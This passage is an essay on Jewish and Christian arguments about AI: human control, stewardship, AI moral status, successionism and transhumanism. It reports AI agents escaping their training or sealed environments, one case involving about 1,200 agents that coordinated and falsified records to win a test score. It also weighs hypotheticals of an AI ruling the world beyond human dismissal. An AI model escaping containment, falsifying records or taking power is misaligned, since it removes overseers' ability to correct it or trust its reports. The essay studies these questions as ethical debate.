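On 23 October 2025, Jewish and Christian leaders signed a Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rome. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists signatories including Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals; Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition; Rabbi David Bashevkin; Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute; and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, an organisation concerned with faith and science. The signatories also included Ryan T. Anderson and Carter Snead of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington (EPPC, 2025).

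The signatories begin from the image of God, which they believe gives all people dignity, rights, a capacity to create alongside God, and a responsibility to look after humanity and the world. They then set out five principles, that AI should be accurate, be transparent, protect privacy and security, respect human dignity, and serve the common good.

Human control isn't one of the five, but the signatories demand elsewhere that AI be "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". They also say nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the broader public. They add, "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." This sentence makes control, and perhaps low status, a condition of serving human good. That claim may be true, but the signatories would need to argue for it.

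American evangelicals had addressed some of these issues six years earlier. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands* calls it the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. The statement has 12 articles, each with affirmations and denials (Christianity Today, 2019). Nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed it, and Biblical Recorder quotes their view that each human being has worth, dignity and moral agency "distinct from all creation".

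In a single sentence of the first article, the signers make a claim about control and another about status. They deny that anyone should use technology to usurp the dominion God entrusted solely to humanity, or assign it human worth or moral agency. Their tone was calmer than that of the leaders in Rome. They told Christians not to fear any technological development because, in words The Christian Post quotes, "nothing will ever supplant the image of God". In 2019 the examples that came to mind were Siri, Alexa and driverless cars. By 2025 religious leaders were discussing machines that could outperform everyone, and some in the same community wanted a limit that companies must not exceed.

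### Serving human good

The demand about purpose follows from the image of God with very little help:

1. Every human being bears God's image, so nobody may treat a human being merely as a means.
2. God asks people to use whatever power they have for the good of others who bear his image.
3. AI gives the people who build and use it a great deal of power.
4. Therefore they must direct it towards human good.

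The added premise is the command to love one's neighbour, which Jews find in Leviticus and Christians find in both Leviticus and the Gospels. Torjesen cites this command, along with the duties to protect "the least of these" and to care for creation, when she explains why she signed in Rome. A secular ally can reach the same conclusion from ordinary decency.

The allies might still disagree about what human good includes. If a chatbot leaves a man contented but friendless, nearly everyone in the coalition would say it has failed him. If it leaves him with plenty of friends but no interest in prayer, a rabbi may think it has seriously harmed him, while an atheist may see no harm. The leaders in Rome wanted technology to enhance spiritual life, which a secular organisation could hardly promise.

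Serving human good also differs from doing good in general. Derek Shiller, the philosopher who argues for replacing humanity with happier artificial beings, could program an AI to produce as much well-being as possible for everyone, present and future. By his reasoning, that AI might conclude that we should be replaced by something better. The demand about purpose rules this out only if it gives human beings a protected place, which a believer can justify by the inviolability of each person. This doesn't mean that AI should serve only human interests. The signatories in Rome also endorsed Pope Francis's requirement that AI development take account of the ecosystem.

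### Dominion and the duty to keep control

The religious argument for control starts from God's command in Genesis 1:28 that human beings rule over other creatures:

1. God gave human beings authority over the earth.
2. That authority extends to the machines they make.
3. Human beings may not permanently give it away.
4. Therefore human beings must keep authority over AI.

Genesis mentions fish, birds and land animals but not computers. However, people make computers from the earth's sand and metals, and if J. Richard Middleton is right that the mandate covers crafts such as metalworking, it's reasonable to think it also covers what those crafts produce.

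The difficult premise is that people may not give their authority away. Genesis doesn't contain this rule, and people can transfer some kinds of authority. A king can abdicate, and the owner of a house can give it to anyone she likes.

Believers can defend the premise with the idea of stewardship, that people hold the earth in trust for God, who still owns it. A steward running an absent owner's estate may hire a farm manager who knows far more about wheat than he does. He may let the manager decide what to plant and when to harvest, but he may not give him the estate, however talented the manager is, because it belongs to the owner. Muslims have a similar idea in Qur'an 33:72, where God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which decline it, and human beings take it on.

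Stewardship therefore permits extensive delegation, provided that people can take the power back. A hospital may let an AI read every scan. A government may even let one set interest rates, if it keeps the means and competence to overrule the AI. But dependence could make delegation irreversible without anyone having decided that it should be, for example if a country had no economists left who understood what the AI was doing.

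A control successionist might answer that a steward's main duty is to the estate, so a steward who clings to his job is vain if the manager would run the estate far better without interference. This is a fair point against some stewards, but it gives them a reason to consult the owner, not to act as the owner. An atheist would say there is nobody to consult, and so would need a different reason for thinking that humanity has no right to give away its authority.

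### Lynn White's charge

Environmentalists have tended to distrust appeals to dominion since 1967, when the American historian Lynn White Jr. published *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* in *Science*. White argued that Christianity, especially in its Western form, had taught people that God made the natural world for their benefit. Pagans had believed that trees, springs and hills had guardian spirits, which people had to placate before cutting or digging. White thought that Christians made it possible to exploit nature without caring about it by suppressing that belief. He concluded that Christianity bore a huge burden of guilt for the ecological crisis. White, a churchgoer, wanted to reform the religion rather than abandon it, and he proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists.

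If White described the doctrine correctly, it would be dangerous to use against AI. If dominion means that the more powerful creature may do as it likes with the weaker, an AI more powerful than we are could claim dominion over us on the same grounds.

The usual reply is that God's grant of dominion comes with duties. In Genesis 2:15, God puts the first human in a garden to "till" and "keep" it, and the Hebrew verbs can also mean to serve and to guard. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, opens with both this calling and the image of God. In his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis had already denied that being in God's image justifies absolute domination over other creatures.

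This is a good account of how believers should read Genesis, but White's claim was about how they had read it. In a 1989 book on how people had interpreted Genesis 1:28, the historian Jeremy Cohen found that Jews and Christians before modern times rarely, if ever, took the verse as permission to exploit the environment selfishly. They were much more interested in what it implied about sex, marriage and God's covenant. Later readers are harder to defend. Francis Bacon, one of the founders of modern science, hoped in the seventeenth century that the arts and sciences would restore the dominion that humanity lost in the Fall. So White seems to have been wrong about most of the verse's history, but closer to the truth about the period in which people built industrial technology.

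The stewardship reply also makes dominion easier to criticise, because a steward, unlike an owner, has failed if he neglects what he was given to look after. A successionist will point to the state of the climate and ask whether humanity deserves to remain steward. Believers can answer that only the one who appointed a steward may dismiss him, but they must still accept that his conduct matters.

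### A benevolent ruler

Two hypothetical cases show how far an AI's purpose can be separated from human control over it. In the first, an AI has governed the world for eighty years. Nobody goes hungry, cancer is rare, and only the old remember the last war. People raise families, play music and worship as they please. They elect local councils, which decide minor matters such as festivals and the colour of the bus shelters. The AI decides everything larger, and nobody can dismiss it. It has never lied to anyone, and its only aim has been to make people's lives go well.

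This AI serves human good even though humans don't control it, so it looks like a counterexample to the claim by the signatories in Rome that AI can serve humanity only by remaining a tool.

The most practical objection is that nobody could have known eighty years ago that the AI would turn out like this, and there would have been no remedy if it had turned out badly. That is an excellent reason not to take the risk, but it supports control only as a safeguard. It would no longer apply if people somehow became certain that the AI was good.

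Another objection is that governing ourselves is part of flourishing, so the people in the story aren't doing as well as they seem. Catholic social teaching makes a similar point in its principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should not take over what individuals and smaller communities can do for themselves. The leaders in Rome complained that AI systems are already "subordinating human judgment and agency". Yet most people who have ever lived had no say in how they were governed. Medieval peasants didn't, small children don't, and a man with a severe intellectual disability may never make a political judgement. Believers don't think that such people are incapable of living well. If self-government is part of human good, it must be either a good that belongs to humankind as a whole or one good among many, which a person can lack and still flourish.

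The distinctively religious objection is that God gave humanity a task, and being comfortable doesn't fulfill it. If a woman asks a friend to look after her garden, he may borrow a robot mower. But if he gives the robot's owner the only key to the garden and goes home, he has let her down, even if the lawn looks good. This objection applies to the benevolent AI no matter how well it rules, but it depends on the premise that people may not give their authority away.

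Being ruled can't be degrading in itself for believers, since they hope to live under the perfect rule of God. Some of them would object that the people in the story have given a machine the unconditional trust that belongs to God. The signatories in Rome urge people to refuse to "idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements", which would be somewhat harder if an AI had abolished hunger. 1 Samuel 8 is a partial precedent. When the Israelites demand a king, God tells the prophet Samuel that they have rejected God as their king, has Samuel warn them what kings do, and then lets them have one. A control successionist could take some encouragement from God allowing this, although Israel's kings died, and prophets could tell them they were wrong.

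On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, wrote that they would prefer never to build superintelligence if building it meant that humanity lost control of its own future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also warn that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

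They propose that AI companies agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, so the commitment may already have set back its work. But nobody has defined what surrendering control would mean, so it would be hard to tell whether a company had broken a promise never to do it.

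### An oppressive owner

In the other case, the AI belongs to five people who run a company, and it does exactly what they want. They use it to read everyone's messages, fly armed drones and do nearly all the work people once did for wages. They give food and housing to families who cooperate and take both away from families who complain.

Humans control this AI completely, and it is aligned by the usual definition. If the only demand is that AI remain a tool under human control, these five people have met it. Yet almost everybody on earth would be better off under the benevolent ruler.

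Pope Leo XIV addresses this danger in paragraphs 107–111 and 129 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. He also calls for "disarming" AI, meaning preventing it from dominating humanity. On a natural reading, this would rule out both an AI that rules in its own right and one that its owners use to dominate others. Many AI safety researchers concentrate on whether a system will do what its developers want. A coalition that included Leo would also have to ask who the developers are and who can stop them.

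Some developers ask this too. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered…* (2026) reports that Altman worried in an August interview that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, with nobody else having a say. He has an interest in seeming trustworthy on this point, since OpenAI would be one of those companies.

The image of God gives believers a strong reason to want control shared. In Genesis, God gives everyone the royal title and authority over animals and the earth, but he doesn't put any human being under another. Augustine drew on this in *The City of God*, where he argued that God wanted rational creatures made in his image to rule only over irrational ones, so humans would rule beasts and not other humans. He thought slavery resulted from sin, though he didn't conclude that Christians had to abolish it.

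The demand about control therefore needs rewording, because it isn't enough for just any human to be in charge. If God gave the office to humankind jointly, then the people who direct powerful AI must answer to everyone else. Calvin University's *About Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025) uses the phrase "responsible human control" in its summary of the Rome statement, and "responsible" is an important qualification. The signatories' condition that the broader public should want superintelligence before anyone builds it is also important, because the five owners could easily satisfy the condition that it be controllable.

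Sharing control of AI still wouldn't guarantee that it is used for a good purpose. A majority could vote in a fair election to have an AI hunt down an unpopular minority. Believers who care about every image-bearer have to demand both that AI serve human good and that people govern it together, and they have to expect the two demands to conflict sometimes.

### Whether AI may have claims of its own

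The demand about status has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, AI has no moral claims, so nobody can wrong it. In the weak form, AI might have some, but human claims take priority when the two conflict. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which both religious groups and AI safety organisations have signed, addresses personhood as well as control, so a coalition can't avoid the subject altogether.

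The strong form doesn't follow from the claim that humans have the image of God and machines don't, because animals don't have the image either, and the Bible protects them. Deuteronomy forbids a farmer to muzzle an ox while it treads out the grain. In Exodus, the Sabbath is a day of rest for the ox and the donkey as well as for people. To show that AI has no claims, a believer has to add that there is nothing in an AI to harm, which is a claim about consciousness that Genesis can't settle.

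The weak form is easier to support. Genesis 9 ranks human life above animal life because humans bear the image of God. If AI doesn't bear the image, one could reasonably rank its claims below ours too. This depends on the disputed premise that no artefact could bear the image, and it leaves open how much AI's lesser claims would count.

AI companies disagree about this in public. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, changed its rules for users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists abusive behaviour towards its models among the subjects of the changes, which apply from 12 November. The new rules ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases, where someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible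 purpose. People may still lose their temper with Claude, argue with it, write dark fiction or test it.

In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can suffer.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks that even this much is a mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published the month before the ban, he argues that AIs are not conscious and that consciousness is probably possible only in living things, which have to keep themselves alive. He also complains of circular reasoning, because Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status prove nothing when Anthropic trains it on a document that treats that status as uncertain. Above all, he fears that an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible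 to control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that after the ban he called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous" and said that Microsoft wouldn't do it while he was there.

Suleyman is right that Claude's remarks about itself are poor evidence, but denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be equally poor evidence. His confidence that AIs feel nothing is hard to reconcile with his admission that the science of consciousness is unsettled.

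His separate argument about control might show that telling an AI it has rights is unwise, but the belief that a machine suffers could be dangerous and still be true. His main example also raises a problem for this argument. He describes about 1,200 AI agents that coordinated through about 70,000 messages, broke out of their supposedly sealed environments and falsified records, and he asks readers to imagine how much worse it would have been if the agents had believed they had rights. Perhaps it would have been worse, but they escaped while trying to get a high score on a test, so denying AI any status would not have kept them under control.

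A rule against cruelty to AI also doesn't give AI any authority. A kennel can forbid its staff to kick the dogs and still lock the dogs in at night. A believer who is sure that Claude feels nothing might still support Anthropic's rule because of what cruelty does to the person who practises it. Thomas Aquinas thought that people who are cruel to animals tend to become cruel to one another, and someone who regularly torments an AI that pleads like a person may be forming a habit of cruelty.

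### Service by a being that matters

If an AI were a moral patient, would it be wrong to make it serve us?

If an AI were a moral patient, how people could use it would depend on what sort of moral patient it was. Suppose its interests resembled those of an ox. The Bible lets people put an ox to work within limits, and a believer could do the same with an AI. Its owners would have to avoid causing it needless suffering, and they might have to give it something like a day of rest, if it were possible to determine what rest would be for a machine.

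Keeping an AI subordinate would be harder to justify if its inner life were as rich as ours. Owning it would look very much like slavery, and people who retell the Exodus story every Passover should find that uncomfortable. Augustine justified human rule over animals by their lack of reason, so his argument doesn't support ruling over a machine that reasons.

An engineer might try to avoid the problem by designing an AI that loves to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen defended this idea in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He argued that a robot that really enjoys doing laundry gets what it wants by doing it, and that nobody has taken any other life away from it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in a 2020 essay on designing AI with rights. They argue that anyone who creates a being that deserves as much consideration as a human should give it self-respect and the freedom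 to explore other values. Otherwise, its makers could design it to sacrifice its life for their slightest convenience and justify this by saying it was happy to do so.

Believers have long thought about a similar question, because many of them hold that God made human beings to love and serve him. They don't usually think that this wrongs anyone, but they also hold that God left people able to refuse and that he wants their good for their own sake. To use this comparison, an AI company would have to give its machines the same freedom, and most of its customers probably wouldn't want machines that could refuse to serve them.

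Moral equality would affect the three demands differently. An AI that was our equal could still have a duty to serve human good, as every person has a duty to serve their neighbours, but we'd owe it the same in return. The claim that nothing about it could compete with human interests would be false. Control might still be justified, but on new grounds. Hospitals supervise young surgeons who have done nothing wrong, and governments quarantine innocent travellers who may be carrying a disease. People could similarly restrain a powerful AI because they didn't yet know whether it was safe. They would owe it an honest effort to find out, and if they became sure it was safe, they'd need another reason to keep restraining it.

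## Believers who welcome AI successors or leave the outcome to God

Some people who believe in the image of God don't oppose AI succession, contrary to what the alliance argument predicts. They reject different steps of the argument, so they don't form a single group. They include a Jesuit who thought evolution was still under way and a Baptist pastor who finds AI in the Book of Revelation.

### An unfinished humanity

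Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, believed that evolution had a direction. In his view, matter had given rise to life, life had given rise to thought, and human minds were now joining into a single thinking layer around the planet, the noosphere. He expected everything to converge eventually on Christ, at what he called the Omega Point. Technology excited him, and in a passage that Hefner (2002) quotes in *Technology and Human Becoming*, he wrote that exploding the atom had given people a taste for "super-creativeness", and he hoped they would learn to arrange every kind of matter.

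Teilhard didn't expect humanity to disappear, though he might seem like a religious forerunner of AI successionism. In the epilogue to *The Phenomenon of Man*, which the online encyclopedia INTERS reprints, Christ gathers up all the consciousness on earth and transforms it, and God becomes "all in all". Teilhard insists that this union annihilates nothing and that each element in it reaches fulfilment. Elsewhere in the book he calls humanity irreplaceable. He was describing the transformation of existing minds rather than their extinction while other minds carry on.

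Teilhard could therefore accept the ban on replacement, but he would dispute many of its defenders' assumption that protecting humanity means keeping it as it is. Those defenders could fairly ask him how to tell fulfilment from dissolution. If a million people joined their minds to an AI and none could remember their own name afterwards, it would be hard to believe that each of them had been fulfilled.

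Frank Tipler, an American mathematical physicist, took over the Omega Point but not the attachment to humanity. Tipler, in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, presents it as an all-knowing, all-powerful and personal God. He cares about persons, but he doesn't mind whether they are human. In *The physics of immortality* (Tipler, 1994), he wrote that the death of our species, beyond the deaths of individuals, is an evil "only for a limited value system", because what matters is that we think and feel. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, gives the most direct welcome to AI successors by any of these believers:

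1. The Sun will one day engulf the Earth and destroy everything still living on it.
2. Humans made of flesh will never cross interstellar space.
3. AIs will be able to, and so will human "downloads", people whose minds have been copied into computers.
4. Therefore only AIs and downloads can carry intelligent life on, and we have no reason to fear them.

He expects no fighting, since the AIs will have a whole universe to expand into and any human who likes can join them.

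Tipler denies the premise that human beings have a special worth as human beings. Someone who accepts that premise can reply that the Sun will not engulf the Earth for billions of years, so nobody needs to make way for AIs this century. His argument would at most justify sending AIs to other stars, and people could still keep this planet. It also isn't clear that a download would be the person it was copied from. Tipler is poor evidence of where religious anthropology leads, because he says he derives his God from "scientific materialism rather than revelation". In *Frank Tipler's Physical Eschatology*, Mutschler complains that the theory glorifies technology and is insensitive to ethics.

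### The created co-creator

Philip Hefner, a Lutheran theologian in Chicago, has had more influence on how theologians discuss technology. In the early 1980s he began to call human beings God's "created co-creators", creatures who depend on God and also make new things with him. In *Theology's Truth and Scientific Formulation*, he says their purpose is to stretch the systems of nature so that those systems can take part freely in God's purposes.

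He later applied the idea to robots in a 2022 essay quoted by Patheos' *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023). He reasoned that the better robots serve human needs, the more like us they will become, until the human co-creator "will have created its own co-creator". This seems to threaten the premise that no artefact bears God's image, because if the image consists in being a co-creator, a robot that becomes one would bear it too.

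Hefner tells Patheos that he would rather ask whether robots function like humans than whether they are human. A dog trained to fetch a beer from the fridge is still a dog, he says. Lutherans likewise speak of doing God's work with their own hands without concluding that they are God. But a defender of the premise needs to show that the robot lacks God's image, and showing that it isn't human doesn't establish that. A better reply, suggested by Hefner's wording, is that God appointed human beings to work with him, whereas the robot would be working with us, towards goals we had set.

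Hefner writes more about human purpose than about what might come after humans. His 2002 article makes a point about imagination using the film *A.I.*, in which humans have died out by the forty-first century and the robots admire them for having wished for things that did not exist. He also suggests that films of this kind may express a belief that mortal creatures have worth of their own, and he paraphrases the Lutheran doctrine of grace as "It's okay to be mortal." That is hard to reconcile with the idea that we should step aside for something more durable. He also calls some of technology's dangers "demonic", meaning a good thing turned against itself, as when AI that nobody made for an evil purpose ends up killing people.

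Antje Jackelén taught at the same Lutheran school and later became archbishop of the Church of Sweden. In *The Image of God as Techno Sapiens* (2002), she supposes that *Homo sapiens* has evolved into "techno sapiens" or been overtaken by it. She finds "no principal theological reason" to denounce such a development altogether, since Christians have long located God's image in reason or morality rather than in the body. She sees a likeness to the signs of the Messiah in Matthew's Gospel, where the blind see, the deaf hear and the lame walk. But that list ends with good news for the poor, and she doubts that the poor would be the ones to benefit.

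This comes close to dropping the ban on replacement. However, "techno sapiens" covers both a woman with a brain chip and a machine that has replaced her, and it is much easier not to object to the woman. Jackelén also asks why God became human if humans are only a stage, a difficulty that a defender of the ban would want to press. She asks, too, who will be raised from the dead if most of history turns out to be posthuman. She leaves both questions open and says she has mostly asked questions rather than answered them.

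### Ilia Delio and the idea of AI as a tool

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University, is the best-known proponent of Teilhard's ideas in discussions of AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar*, she said that she doesn't see present-day humans as "the final end of evolution" and that we are "already post human, in many ways".

Delio was talking about people whom technology has already changed, such as the young, whose brains she thinks now process information differently, though out of context her remark sounds like posthumanism. She told the same audience that every person has a "divine beauty" and isn't disposable. She wants technology to slow down and poor communities to have a say in it. Her position allows for human transformation without a fixed end point. She treats what is worth preserving about *Homo sapiens* as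 an open question, which will make some allies uneasy.

She would contest the demand that AI stay subordinate, at least when people put it in terms of tools. She thinks it is a mistake to treat technology as an object outside us, because it grows out of biological life and is changing us as we use it. She called it naive to suppose that religious people could hold technology off and stay human in the meantime.

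Noreen Herzfeld, who shared the platform, gave a reply that broadly supports human control. She said that human beings evolved to live on this planet with the rest of nature, and AI did not. She worried most about autonomous weapons, which could make war too fast for anyone to supervise and leave nobody accountable for the dead. This seems right even if Delio is correct about where technology comes from, since languages also grow out of the people who speak them, and speakers are still responsible for what they say.

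### Religious transhumanists

The Christian Transhumanist Association's 2026 home page, *AI could remake the world—or end it*, has a title that an AI safety group could have written. Members affirm that God's mission includes transforming humanity, and that Christ calls them to join in by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. Its leader, Micah Redding, said in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* that he disagrees with many secular transhumanists but likes working with people who take seriously visions such as the lion lying down with the lamb.

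These Christians accept the doctrine of the image of God. In *Transformative Theology*, the Christian Transhumanist Association names the doctrine as its distinctive emphasis. Members hope that technology, together with following Christ, will help them "grow into our identity as humans made in the image of God". Succession would defeat that hope because no humans would be left to grow into that identity.

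The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, holds a similar view based on a different theology. Latter-day Saints teach that people are God's children and can become like him, which they call exaltation. The association counts science and technology among the means God has provided for this. A believer who hopes for exaltation hopes to become godlike himself, so an AI that became godlike in his place would not fulfill that hope.

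Other Christians object to the whole programme. Winyard (2020) argues in *Transhumanism* that it would overturn boundaries God has set for his creatures. By contrast, the theologian Ron Cole-Turner holds that Christians have always seen human nature as something sin and grace can reshape. A critic in Mind Matters (2022) replies to him that human nature is fixed and final. Ted Peters writes in Patheos' *H+ 2* that redemption is a gift of grace, not an achievement of technology, and that the truly human person is the one God raises from the dead.

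People on both sides of this dispute could sign a statement against replacing humanity. They would probably still disagree about moving a human mind into a computer, which Winyard would see as crossing a boundary and some transhumanists would see as human growth.

Calvin Mercer, an academic adviser to the Christian association, goes further, and his argument challenges the premise that no artefact bears the image. In *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings*, Mercer (2020) borrows Hefner's idea and suggests that God might use human co-creators to make other species, perhaps more advanced than ours. On whether such beings could be saved, he cites the precedent of the apostle Paul, who persuaded the early church to admit Gentiles without circumcising them. If Christians could accept that, Mercer thinks, they might one day accept a superintelligence, though theologians would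 first have to ask whether such beings had free will and whether they were fallen. He also mentions Pope Francis's remark in 2014 that he would baptise Martians if they asked.

Mercer wants the church to add robots as members without replacing its human ones. But after the church admitted Gentiles, the precedent he cites, they soon outnumbered Jews among Christians, and for centuries many churches taught that the church had superseded Israel as God's people. A rabbi in the coalition might well remember this if someone proposed admitting a more advanced species. Defenders of the ban on replacement don't have to reject Mercer's robots, but they should ask what would prevent the robots from later claiming to have superseded humans as God's people.

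### AI as a gift from God

In May 2026 an intern named Aimé Gérard raced a humanoid robot at sorting packages for ten hours. He sorted 12,924, only 192 more than the robot, and finished exhausted and blistered. Jonathan Barlow, a Presbyterian trained as a historian of theology, describes the race in the Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*. He thinks such contests rest on a mistake he calls commensurability, measuring humans and machines on one scale. Technologists make it when they rank both by intelligence and predict that AI will supersede us. Christians make it too, he argues, when they try desperately to prove that AI cannot really reason or create.

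Barlow bases human dignity on Christ instead. He points out that angels can reason and speak, yet God did not become an angel or an AI. This lets Barlow readily acknowledge what AI can do. Like Okeke, he calls AI *imago hominis*, the image of man, and he believes God has given it to help people with their work. In Exodus, the craftsman Bezalel built God's tabernacle using treasure that the Israelites had carried out of Egypt. Barlow wonders whether androids could be a similar gift, developed first by people outside the faith.

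In *Logos-Like Machines*, an essay for the magazine *Crisis*, the Catholic writer Primeau (2026) argues that God made human beings intelligent and creative, so they have naturally tried for centuries to imitate the intellect itself. He concludes that Christians should expect AI and receive it as a good thing, "in theory, at least". He adds the qualification because pride so often drives human inventiveness, and he notes that Genesis traces metalworking to the descendants of Cain, the first murderer. He thinks "diabolical ambition" has fatally infected transhumanism.

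Neither writer is a successionist. Both value human beings as image-bearers, and Barlow expects AI to serve them. Their essays are a problem for the alliance mainly because they cast doubt on its last premise, that people who hold these beliefs will join a campaign. People who don't expect a disaster have little reason to organise against one. Barlow wants Christians to receive AI "with thanksgiving rather than with fear", and Primeau doubts that either utopia or apocalypse is likely.

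An ally could reply that people can be grateful for a gift and still have to decide how much of it to accept, and how fast. Barlow's argument that human and machine worth can't be measured on the same scale also works only against successionists who think machines will be worth more than we are. It offers no protection against a transfer of power to machines, which could destroy us even if they aren't our rivals in worth.

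Barlow supplies some of what is missing. He thinks people must keep enforcing the distinction between themselves and AI, because AI is made of human language and people are tempted to hand over their judgement and conscience to it. He asks whether they should avoid using personal pronouns for AI or keep it out of parts of human life. An opponent of succession could accept this and propose keeping AI out of irreversible decisions first.

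### Trusting God to prevent extinction

Another group of believers may accept every moral premise in the argument and still see nothing to do. Their reasoning, spelled out, would go like this:

1. God controls history and has promised how it will end.
2. At the end, Christ will return to people who are still alive.
3. Therefore AI cannot wipe out humanity.
4. Therefore believers need not work to stop it from doing so.

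Popular Christian writing often tries to relieve fear of AI, which can be a first step toward leaving the outcome to God. Compelling Truth's *Should Christians be scared of AI?* tells readers that nothing in the spiritual realm will thwart God's plans. Denison Forum's *The peril of AI and the path to transcendent hope* cites Paul's assurance that in Christ "all things hold together". People who stop being afraid can keep working to influence the outcome, but they can also easily stop.

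Even taken literally, the promises guarantee less than they seem to. Revelation 9 describes the death of a third of humankind, which today would be more than 2.5 billion people. A reader who expects Christ to return to living people can conclude that somebody will survive, but not that his own grandchildren will, or that they will have any say in how they live. The conclusion that people can therefore leave the outcome to God is weaker still. In Matthew's Gospel, the Devil tells Jesus to jump off the temple because God has promised that angels will catch him, and Jesus answers that one must not put God to the test. A company that built a machine it couldn't control and trusted God to intervene would be putting God to the test in the same way.

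Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, gives physics the role of providence, claiming that an ethical system built into science will keep AIs from destroying humanity even if they want to. He adapts Paul's question about God in Romans 8: "If the laws of physics be for us, who can be against us?" The theologian Pannenberg (1997), in *Modern Cosmology*, traces Tipler's theory to the principle that intelligent life, once it has emerged, can never disappear. A universe containing only AIs would satisfy that principle, so it doesn't guarantee that humans in particular will survive.

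Other believers are calm because they think machines lack what a takeover requires. Stevens (2025), in *Will AI See Humanity as Termites?*, presents a book by the engineers Bryan and Greg Trilli, who argue that AI cannot wake up and seize the world because it has no autonomous soul. A technologist writing in Christianity Today objected that Stephen Hawking's forecast, in which AI supersedes slowly evolving humans, presumes that there is no God and people are no different from objects.

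A system can do damage without a soul, so these writers' firm belief in the premise about artefacts does not make a ban on replacement unnecessary. The AI agents in Suleyman's example did not need to be conscious to escape. Even if Hawking was wrong about what people are, he could have been right about what a machine might do to them.

### AI as a sign of the end

Joseph Hutchinson, 74, preaches to about 150 people at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, reports a sermon in which Hutchinson used Revelation to explain how AI fits into the end times and warned that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson said that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

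Prophecy writers most often connect AI with Revelation 13, where an image of a beast speaks and people must worship it. Compelling Truth reports that some believers think AI might be able to create such an image. Others worry about something closer to succession. The commentator Kinley told CBN's *Why the Explosion of Artificial Intelligence Should Have Christians on Alert* that society was moving towards "replacing humanity just about every way possible", from labour to thought to writing.

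Despite their alarm, these believers may not be good recruits for the alliance. Those who think AI is part of a sequence of events that God has foretold may believe that nobody can stop it, and that the right response is to warn people, convert them and refuse to worship the beast. Those who take each disaster as confirmation of their faith also have a weaker motive to prevent the next one. Hutchinson told Higgins that when people hear more predictions of doom, they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right.

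The same reading can lead believers to oppose particular policies. Revelation 13 describes a beast with authority over every nation, which Compelling Truth interprets as a coming world government. If a secular member of the coalition proposed an international agency with the power to shut down data centres anywhere, even the believers most afraid of AI might oppose it because it resembles the beast's government.

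Believers need not be passive, though, and the best arguments against passivity come from within the faith. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026), one of the evangelicals who signed the Rome statement, argues that a pro-human worldview "won't emerge spontaneously" and that people must shape AI before it shapes them. Jones (2025) makes a similar appeal in *God, Humanity and AI*, published on a Seventh-day Adventist website. He says that religion has a "grave responsibility" and that technology companies have not adequately addressed the bigger risks. His appeal comes from a church that takes the end of the world seriously and traces its origins to people who expected Christ to return in 1844.

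The Bible also has examples of what to do about a disaster God has foretold. In Genesis, Joseph tells Pharaoh that God has fixed a seven-year famine, and in the same speech advises him to store grain. Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but its people change their ways and God spares them. Jonah is furious that his prophecy has failed, and God responds by asking why he shouldn't care about a city of more than 120,000 people.

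## Secular reasons for rejecting succession, compared with religious ones

An atheist can't object to succession on the grounds that God wants humanity to continue. Most secular opponents also don't want to claim that human beings are the most important things in the universe, so they try to show that people may refuse to make way for machines without believing either claim.

### Loyalty to humanity

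The philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case of this sort in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay that appeared in 2006, three years after his death. He was replying to Peter Singer, who thinks that species membership has no moral importance in itself, and he had animals in mind rather than machines. He argued as follows:

1. Nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view.
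2. Things can still be important to somebody, and human beings are important to human beings.
3. "It's a human being" already works as a reason. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are.
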